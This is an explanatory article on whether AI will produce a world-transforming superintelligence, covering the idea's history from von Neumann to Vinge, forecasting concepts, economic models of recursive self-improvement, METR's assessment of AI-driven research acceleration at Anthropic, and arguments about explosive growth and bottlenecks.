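# Will AI create a new form of intelligence that makes the world unrecognisable, and how should forecasters treat the claim?

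## What exactly is being claimed?

Superintelligence is the usual name for an AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. No such system exists, but since the 1960s some mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers have argued that people will probably build one, and that it would change the world so quickly and so much that nobody who lived before it would recognise the result.

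Opinions on this vary unusually widely. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) says in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or even whether it is possible. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects one by 2030 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. They disagree about more than the date, and the history of the idea helps explain why.

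### From von Neumann to Vinge

The claim later took its name, "the singularity", from an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing. He died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about how technology was advancing faster and faster. It seemed to be heading for an "essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. (In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for example by going to infinity.) Ulam's summary does not mention intelligent machines, and nobody can tell how much of its wording was von Neumann's.

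Ulam also wrote that von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War, and about the fighting itself, were mostly "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but he was wrong. Ulam suspected that von Neumann took too rational a view of history.

Other early statements came closer to the modern idea. In lectures in 1949, von Neumann described a critical level of complexity above which machines could produce machines more complex than themselves, in a process that could become "explosive" (quoted in a timeline in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing thought that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people.

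The British statistician I. J. Good made the full argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it "more probable than not" that this would happen within the twentieth century, and that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way".

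It follows from the definition that a machine that surpasses everybody at everything also surpasses them at designing machines. The definition leaves open whether anyone can build the first one, and how much better each later machine would be than the one before it, which is the subject of the next section.

Good got the date wrong but was more accurate about the design. He expected a very large artificial neural network, with a strong command of language, that would learn partly by positive and negative reinforcement. This is a fair outline of the AI systems of the 2020s, although he also thought that tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons. Understanding how such a machine might work did not help him predict when it would arrive. Newport dismisses the AI companies' talk of self-improving models as a "warmed-over version" of this 1960s argument. The argument's age is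 weak evidence either way, since a missed date counts against the predicted timing more than against the mechanism.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge named the idea the "technological singularity". According to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he first used the phrase on a panel in 1982 and published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. His best-known statement of it is a talk he gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In the abstract of the fuller text, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

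The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years. So Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ran out in 2023, and the wider window has about four years left. He relied largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. His forecast is better than most in this field because it gives dates and names a sign that would count against it, which was hardware performance levelling off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work.

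Vinge also distinguished his idea from von Neumann's. He took von Neumann to be thinking of ordinary technical progress that becomes very fast. For Vinge, the essential event is the creation of something more intelligent than people, after which, he thought, the old ways of predicting the world fail. His possible routes to it included computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

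Later writers used "singularity" for several of these ideas at once. *The Singularity* (David Chalmers, 2010) distinguishes a loose sense (rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences), a strict sense (speed and intelligence going to infinity) and a core sense, which is Good's intelligence explosion. Using two separate terms is clearer. The intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that each improvement makes the next one come sooner. The Singularity is Vinge's point at which prediction breaks down. The feedback loop could run for a while and then fade without leading to the Singularity.

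### AI in December 2026

AI systems now do some work that no person had managed. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, by the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), collects much of the evidence. One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For certain software tasks, the horizon at a 50% success rate has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. During 2026 AI systems found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. In November a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, found that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks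 at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI itself probably accounts for most of the current acceleration. These abilities are uneven. Patel, despite his confidence about 2030, calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like OpenAI's GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

### Three claims in one

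People who expect superintelligence soon tend to tell a single story. Williams splits it into three claims and notes that each one joins a direction to a speed and a scale. Set out in full, they look like this:

| Claim | Direction | Speed | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | AI takes over work on building better AI | Within a few years | Most of the work, with a dramatic gain in the pace of progress |
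| Superintelligence | AI becomes more capable than people | Soon after that | Far beyond the best humans at virtually every cognitive task |
| Transformation | AI changes how people live | Very shortly after superintelligence arrives | Perhaps a century of technological progress in a decade, or economic growth without precedent |

The table makes it easier to see what a sceptic is denying. In Williams's view, the best sceptical arguments show, at most, that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier and less powerful, and social change more gradual than believers expect. They do not count against the claims in the direction column. Williams is broadly sympathetic to these arguments but finds none of them conclusive, and he thinks that being right about direction matters a great deal even if the dates are wrong.

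Chalmers held a position of this kind in 2010. He defended the argument for superintelligence but allowed centuries for it to arrive, where Good and Vinge had allowed decades. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, but put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. Newport goes further and thinks superintelligence, if it is possible at all, is many key innovations away, and that making today's language models larger will not be nearly enough to reach it. METR's finding is evidence that AI can help build AI, but it does not show that this help leads to superintelligence, which is the step Newport disputes most strongly.

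One of these claims can also be true without the others. AI could speed up AI research and still run into limits well short of superintelligence. People could build a superintelligence slowly, without any feedback loop. A very capable AI could exist for years while hospitals, courts and building firms carried on much as before. The full story requires every step to happen, so its probability is the product of each step's probability, given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose someone gives self-improvement a 70% chance, superintelligence 70% if self-improvement happens, and rapid transformation 70% if both do. They should give the full story only about a 34% chance, even though they think each step is likely.

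### What "a new form of intelligence" could mean

The claim can be read in at least three ways, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, briefly describes each.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. Vinge imagined a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers, so it would do a year of thinking in about half a minute of their time. He called this "weak superhumanity".

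A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together. This is easy in software but not in biology, because a company can copy a trained system, skills included, as many times as it has computers to run it. Extra minds help most when a job divides into parts. The reading-group guide gives the example of finding a fact on the internet, which doesn't divide well. A person who worked ten times faster would find the fact in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once might be only a little quicker than one.

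A quality superintelligence is a mind that can do things people cannot do at all in practice, just as people can do things other animals cannot. Vinge called his version "strong superhumanity" and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. He thought the difference was profound but admitted that it was hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like.

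Present AI systems already have much of the speed and the ability to be copied, so by those definitions the new form of intelligence is partly here. The dispute is mostly about quality. A proof that had eluded mathematicians for more than 150 years is some evidence of higher quality, though mathematicians can follow and check a proof once they have it, which the dog could not do. The distinction may also matter less over time, because Bostrom argues that each form could eventually produce the others. A large enough group of fast, ordinary minds might invent one of higher quality.

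None of this requires a machine to be conscious. Chalmers proposes to measure intelligence by behaviour alone, because systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whatever was going on inside them. To keep the argument simple, he also assumes that one can measure intelligence and compare it across very different systems. He grants that critics might question this assumption, and says he will consider later in the paper how the argument might work without it.

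### What "unrecognisable" could mean

The claim that more intelligence would transform society rests on a view about what limits progress. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates his book of the same name, Bostrom (2009) suggests that human brain power is arguably the chief limit on how fast civilisation develops. If so, more brain power means faster change. The gain is smaller if other things, such as experiments, construction, laws and habits, also limit the pace.

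The change between 1800 and 2000 is a useful yardstick for "unrecognisable". In 1800 the world had about one billion people, most of whom worked the land. About four in ten children died before the age of five. News travelled no faster than a horse or a ship, except along a few lines of semaphore towers, mainly in France. By 2000 there were six billion people, nearly half of them in towns and cities. Fewer than one in ten children died before five, and a telephone call could cross the world almost instantly. A visitor from 1800 would have been lost in an airport but would have had little trouble understanding marriage, money, landlords, law courts, churches or war.

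Even two centuries of industrial change left much of the world recognisable. If "unrecognisable" means a change as large as the one between 1800 and 2000, the claim comes close to describing what researchers call transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Few people would be surprised by a change of that size over the next two hundred years, so the claim is bold because of how fast it expects the change to happen. At a century of progress per decade, the change would take twenty years. For it to take five, progress would have to be forty times faster than it was between 1800 and 2000.

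Vinge meant an even larger change. He compared it to the rise of human life on Earth, and thought that people might be to the new minds roughly what animals are to people. Evidence that would support a second industrial revolution would be much too weak to support his claim. Anyone who asks for a probability that the world will become "unrecognisable" needs to say which of these changes they mean.

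### How forecasters keep score

Forecasters start from a **base rate**, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. If it rained on 9 of the 30 days last November, 30% is a reasonable starting probability of rain on a day next November, before considering other evidence. The set of past cases is the **reference class**, and choosing a different one can change the answer. Superintelligence might belong with the many inventions whose promoters said they would change everything, or with the two revolutions on the scale of farming and industry.

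**Calibration** is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the events a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. It takes many events, not just one, to show whether a forecaster is calibrated.

The **Brier score** measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance on each of ten days and it rains on seven, each wet day scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each dry day (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, for an average of 0.21. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated but does only slightly better than someone who always says 50%, who would score 0.25. A second forecaster who says 90% before each wet day and 10% before each dry one scores 0.01, because they can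 tell the days apart. Confident mistakes score very badly, with a 99% forecast of something that does not happen scoring 0.98.

A **superforecaster** is a person with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts. Most of these records come from political and economic questions that resolve within months or a few years, which provide enough outcomes to separate skill from luck. Nobody has such a record for forecasting transformations of the whole world.

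## Could AI speed up its own improvement?

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Economists who have modelled the process are less sure. Each improvement gives researchers a better AI to work with but also uses up one of the easier discoveries, leaving harder ones for later. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on which effect is larger.

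### The feedback loop, step by step

AI companies make their models more capable partly by using more computing power and partly by finding better algorithms, which reach the same capability with less of it. The loop runs through the algorithms:

1. Researchers find a way to get the same AI from half as much computing.
2. The company's existing computers can now run twice as many copies of that AI.
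3. The copies do twice as much research as before.
4. They find the next improvement of the same size sooner, unless it takes more than twice as much work.

The number r measures how quickly the work gets harder. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. To double efficiency, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. If AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency also lets it work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

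Suppose the first doubling takes six months and the company never buys another computer:

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings in all (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.8 months | 2.4 months | 26 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 19.7 months | about 27 years |

At r = 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many, including the first, would fit within about 29 months. Real software cannot double in efficiency indefinitely, because any task needs some minimum amount of computing. Progress would instead quickly approach the physical limits, and the formula does not show how far away those are. At r = 0.7, AI still does all the research and improves itself, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

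### Estimates of r

In most industries, from farming to computer chips, total research effort has to keep growing just to maintain steady progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that find the same for AI software if research done by AI itself is excluded, including Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The self-improvement loop depends on that excluded research, because a better AI, unlike a better variety of wheat, can do some of the research that leads to further improvements.

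Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They put both at threefold a year, basing the figure for research effort on growth in staff at the leading AI companies (two- to threefold a year) and in the stock of AI chips (about 3.3-fold). This gives an r of 1, the threshold between progress that speeds up and progress that fades.

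The estimate is sensitive to the assumed yearly gain in efficiency. Other estimates of that gain range from 2.5-fold, for the first stage of training in the largest models, to tenfold, for the whole process. If research effort triples each year, those figures give values of r from about 0.8 to 2.1.

The simple model also assumes that AI does all the research, which is not yet true. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate how much a more capable AI adds to research done by people and AI together. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating by itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since companies began using AI agents to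 write code.

On those numbers, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs, and the authors think it is getting stronger. But the threshold depends on r. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the same formula puts the threshold at about 7%, which AI has already passed. However, OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower r and raise the threshold.

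A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress substantially. In this model, a loop of strength 0.6 would eventually more than double the speed of software progress if staff and computing kept growing at their old rates. Progress would then settle at the new speed instead of continuing to accelerate, so a doubling of the pace would not be enough to show that an intelligence explosion had begun.

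In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham list several things that could make an acceleration fade. They do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What could stop the loop

The most common objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. Researchers test a new algorithm by training models with it, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and that most of the rest went into experiments and models it never released. A million AI systems doing research on the same computers would spend much of their time waiting for results.

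How serious this is depends on how far better thinking can replace experiments. Good researchers choose more informative experiments and abandon bad ideas earlier, but nobody knows how many experiments that can save. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this substitution can go, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of a standard economic model and got divergent results.

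The worked example above leaves out growth in computing power. More capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips to improve AI further. This second feedback loop is slower because it depends on factories and power stations, which AI cannot speed up as easily as it can speed up software.

Progress may also be limited because AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that each use half of the computing. If AI makes one of them ten times more efficient, the total falls by only 45%, and no improvement to that process alone can save more than half. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve made an important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven help to cause "growth spurts", which stall unless AI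 also begins to speed up the other parts.

In some fields, ideas have clearly become harder to find. One example is the search for the fewest steps in which a computer could multiply two very large grids of numbers. The number of steps grows as a power of the grid's size, and between 1969 and 1990 mathematicians cut the best known power from 2.81 to 2.38. Six further improvements since 2010 have together cut it by only 0.0024. Progress in AI algorithms has not slowed like that so far. The time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell about 700-fold by 2026. But the number of people and chips devoted to improving the algorithms also grew enormously.

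### How much does AI help researchers now?

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work, so asking them is not a reliable way to find out. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced software developers' tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The developers took about 20% longer with AI, but believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

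AI tools have improved much since then, and METR began a second trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. In comments that METR (2026) published, one participant admitted to holding back tasks that would take twenty hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. A trial that misses such people and tasks probably understates how much AI helps, and METR judged the results unreliable.

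Staff surveys at AI companies also rely on people's own estimates, which can be inaccurate. In an Anthropic survey in March 2026, the median answer was that AI had made people four times as productive. METR (2026) reviewed the company's use of an earlier survey and found that the answers gave little evidence about the level of risk, because of the small sample, the wording and coarseness of the questions, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

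Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to avoid relying on opinions by starting from the amount of code people produce. Anthropic had reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. To estimate the effect on research output, Kwa (2026) assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped only with that. Under a standard economic formula, each researcher's output would then rise by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

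Kwa found that the answer hardly depends on how easily coding can replace other research work. The quality of the code matters more. AI often uses more lines to do the same job, and people now write programs they would not have bothered with before. A plausible correction for longer code alone lowers the gain to about two. Kwa settled on roughly 2.5, but notes that some colleagues at METR disagree.

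Even that is a gain in what researchers get done. Research as a whole speeds up less, because experiments still need computers. By one rule of thumb Kwa quotes, a 2.8-fold gain for researchers speeds up research about 1.8-fold. Anthropic had said in April that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a doubling. The two statements are compatible because they measure different things.

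### Faster progress on tasks with checkable answers

METR's time horizon is based on testing the AI directly, which avoids the problem of self-reports. At a 50% success rate, GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had one of about twelve hours. At an 80% success rate, Opus 4.6's horizon was only a little over an hour, so the model is far from a dependable replacement for a person working a twelve-hour day.

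*METR Time Horizons* reports that the time horizon now grows about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees a similar pattern in its own tests of hacking skills. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI put the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and had revised this to 4.7 months by February 2026. Two later models did much better than either trend predicted.

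Some of this is the result of human work rather than AI improving itself. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four capability measures it studied, and attributed this to reasoning models, which people invented and which work through a problem at length before answering. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind such models, takes up a large share of companies' computing and that share can no longer grow so quickly.

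These tests also favour work that a computer can mark. In March 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, its researchers showed people who maintain software projects AI-written changes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them. A score on such a benchmark can therefore make an AI look considerably more useful than it is.

The objection is weaker against self-improvement than against wider claims about AI. A computer can check much of the work of improving an algorithm by measuring whether the new version trains a model with less computing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become very good at this narrow kind of work, and speed up its own development, without becoming equally good at most other jobs. AI could then keep improving itself for some time with little effect on the rest of the economy.

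In METR's latest review of the abilities that matter for AI research, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that measurement is also becoming harder.

### Have discoveries sped up?

If AI makes researchers much more productive, people should be discovering things faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looks for this in public records from three fields.

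The clearest change is in computer security. The developers of OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the traffic on the internet, disclosed 6 security flaws in 2025 and 39 in roughly the first seven months of 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. Microsoft was disclosing flaws at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate. The number of flaws of the most serious kinds rose less, as did the number that attackers are known to have used.

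Mathematics has probably sped up, but METR found this harder to measure. It checked several famous lists of unsolved problems and found three problems that people had solved with AI in 2026. The count does not include the Riemann hypothesis, which is on three of those lists. The number of new papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, roughly doubled between January and July, though not every paper contains a discovery.

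The third field, making algorithms more efficient, is the closest to AI research, and METR found no clear acceleration there. It followed seven long-running efforts, including the chess program Stockfish, software for planning and scheduling problems, and a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. AI had made five contributions to the contest, which accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. METR called the result "somewhat of a puzzle" because other researchers had reported that AI could improve algorithms cheaply.

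This is the best public evidence against a strong feedback loop, but there are reasons not to rely on it too heavily. People may have spent far more money on using AI to look for security flaws than on using it to improve a chess program. AI companies also have strong reasons to keep a better training algorithm secret. Anthropic has limited how much its public model, Claude Fable 5, will help with building leading AI models, so outsiders are working with weaker tools than Anthropic's own staff. Finding out whether the loop is running inside a company would require access to its internal research.

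### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR did so between August and October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal figures on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on METR's main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Taking all its evidence together, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said it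 would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computing had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain. If that share and the estimated size of the acceleration are both right, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thought other causes had played a larger part at the end of 2025, when the acceleration began.

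The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

The size of the acceleration also depends on which models are counted. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a single large jump, when Anthropic developed its Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. The difference matters because a jump can come from one good idea or one much larger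 model, while the feedback loop should produce a lasting change of pace.

Readers cannot settle these questions themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help its competitors. The missing evidence includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which would bear directly on r.

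There are signs that the hidden evidence is not weak. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same document made this claim with less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR also thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

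### Will the acceleration continue?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the result is more dramatic than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubled pace. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute, and growth in training compute has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Better algorithms depend on experiments as well as researchers' work. If the two matter equally, researchers must have sped up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Cotra then raises the figure to about ten, because a year of faster research has used up more of the easy ideas.

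Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. This match is only weak support, because people have judged such gains badly before. Squaring also makes the result very sensitive to the starting figure. If the true acceleration is the 1.4 that METR found across all developers, and AI caused only some of it, the same reasoning gives a gain of perhaps two or three times, close to Kwa's July estimate.

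As Cotra points out, ideas keep getting harder to find, so AI has to help more each year just to hold progress at twice its old speed. If Anthropic keeps up the new pace through 2027 without unusual growth in staff or computing, that alone will show that the feedback loop is fairly strong. If the pace rises further under the same conditions, it will be the first good evidence that each improvement makes the next one come sooner. A single year of faster progress is too little to distinguish either case from a one-off gain, although it led many forecasters to bring their dates forward.

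METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, as the technology writer Ben Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that they were seeing "signs of life".

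## If AI becomes that capable, how fast would the world change?

Suppose the early signs of a feedback loop at Anthropic develop into a working one, and a company builds an AI that can do the thinking of any scientist, engineer or manager. The AI would still have to wait for drug trials, building permits and steel deliveries. People who agree about how capable AI will become can therefore disagree about how soon anyone outside the AI companies would notice. Those who expect fast change think the world is mainly short of skilled minds, while those who expect slow change think something else would run short once minds were plentiful.

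### A century of progress in a decade

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They count scientific and intellectual advances as well as new machines. To illustrate the pace, they compress the hundred years after 1925 into one decade. On that timetable, physicists test the first atomic bomb in early 1927, astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours.

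The argument compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by at most about 4% a year worldwide. In early 2025, by the argument's estimates, the cost of running an AI of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run AI was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many AI researchers each year, which is growth of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate.

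Growth like this can go unnoticed for years and then suddenly matter. If AI did 0.01% as much research as people and its output grew 25-fold a year, it would do 0.25% as much as people after one year, about 6% after two, and more than 150% after three.

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not rely on that pace lasting. In their conservative scenario, AI matches all human research effort just as power shortages stop companies from training larger models, and AI does not set off a feedback loop in its own development. Each year, efficiency improves 2.5-fold and the computing power for running AI doubles, so AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade.

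To see how much progress this would buy, they use a standard formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here S is total research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Dividing by A^2.4 accounts for discoveries getting harder as technology advances, since the easiest ones come first. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year, which the paper treats as the normal pace.

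For technology to grow ten times faster, research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It must then grow by 40% a year, ten times the usual rate, to sustain that pace as discoveries get harder. After ten years, effort must be 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620 times its original level. In the conservative scenario, effort reaches ten million times its original level, enough for more than three hundred years of normal progress.

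The margin is so large that the growth rates could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. The formula is a weaker part of the argument, because economists fitted its numbers to a period in which the world's research effort grew roughly twentyfold, and MacAskill and Moorhouse apply them to a ten-million-fold increase.

In a footnote, they try a different formula, which assumes that people first divide up the research that can be done in parallel, which leaves mostly experiments that must be done one after another. Ten million times the effort then makes technology grow only about 13 times as fast, even before allowing for discoveries getting harder. They accept that the case for a tenfold speed-up then "no longer seems clear". As in AI research itself, the outcome depends on how far thinking can replace experiments.

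AI researchers are divided on this. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of their views on a similar argument, that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The typical respondent put the chance that this argument is broadly correct at 41–60%, and the result has hardly changed since 2016.

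### Why the whole economy might speed up

Discoveries can speed up before the world becomes richer or different. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked whether AI could speed up the production of everything people buy. He noted that the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. He defined explosive growth as 30% a year, which would double the economy every two to three years.

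His definition covers using new technology as well as inventing it. Britain and the United States took about 70 years, from around 1880 to 1950, to electrify their factories and homes. With explosive growth, a change of that size would take seven years.

Davidson gives two mechanisms. The first is a feedback loop between ideas and population. For most of history, a better farming method fed more people, who then had more ideas, so growth gradually sped up. Around 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. New ideas then made people richer without increasing their number, and growth levelled off. AI could restart the loop, because its ideas would help to build and pay for more AI, and companies can add computers faster than a country's adult population can grow.

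The second mechanism concerns machines, which add less to output when there are too few people to operate them. Davidson imagines giving a billion excellent laptops to the workers who would gain most from them. The first billion raise output, the next billion raise it less, and by the tenth billion nearly everyone who can use a laptop already has one.

In a common textbook model, having eight times as many machines only doubles output if the number of workers stays fixed. If AI systems can do the workers' jobs, the economy can expand its labour along with its machines, and eight times as much of both produces eight times as much output. The economy can then keep investing part of its output in more machines and AI without diminishing returns. If AI also improves their designs, the growth rate rises.

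The conclusion depends on AI being able to do nearly all jobs, including scientific research, starting businesses and running factories. If AI can do only some of them, Davidson found that the models predict explosive growth only under some assumptions. In 2021 he put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 25%, though he called this estimate unstable and was more confident that the chance was at least 10%. He thought stagnation more likely, at about 40%. The lower figure assumed a chance of just over one in three of explosive growth even if somebody built human-level AI in time.

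One of the objections he found strongest was that an unexpected bottleneck, such as mining raw materials or running slow experiments, would hold everything else back.

### Bottlenecks

A process with ten steps that take ten days each takes 100 days. If AI makes nine of the steps 100 times faster but cannot help with the tenth, the nine take 0.9 days in total and the tenth still takes ten. The whole process then takes 10.9 days, which is about nine times faster. Even if AI did the nine steps instantly, the process would still take ten days.

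The overall gain depends on how much of the original time AI can affect:

| Share of the time that AI can affect | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

An AI that does 90% of a job 100 times faster speeds up the whole job no more than one that does 99% of it ten times faster. Once an AI is fast, taking on more of the remaining steps helps more than getting faster still. A century of progress in a decade would be a tenfold speed-up. If research were a single process of this kind, an AI that did 90% of it instantly would only just achieve that.

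Medicine is harder to speed up. Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test on people and approve. Making discovery 100 times faster would cut the total from ten years to just over seven.

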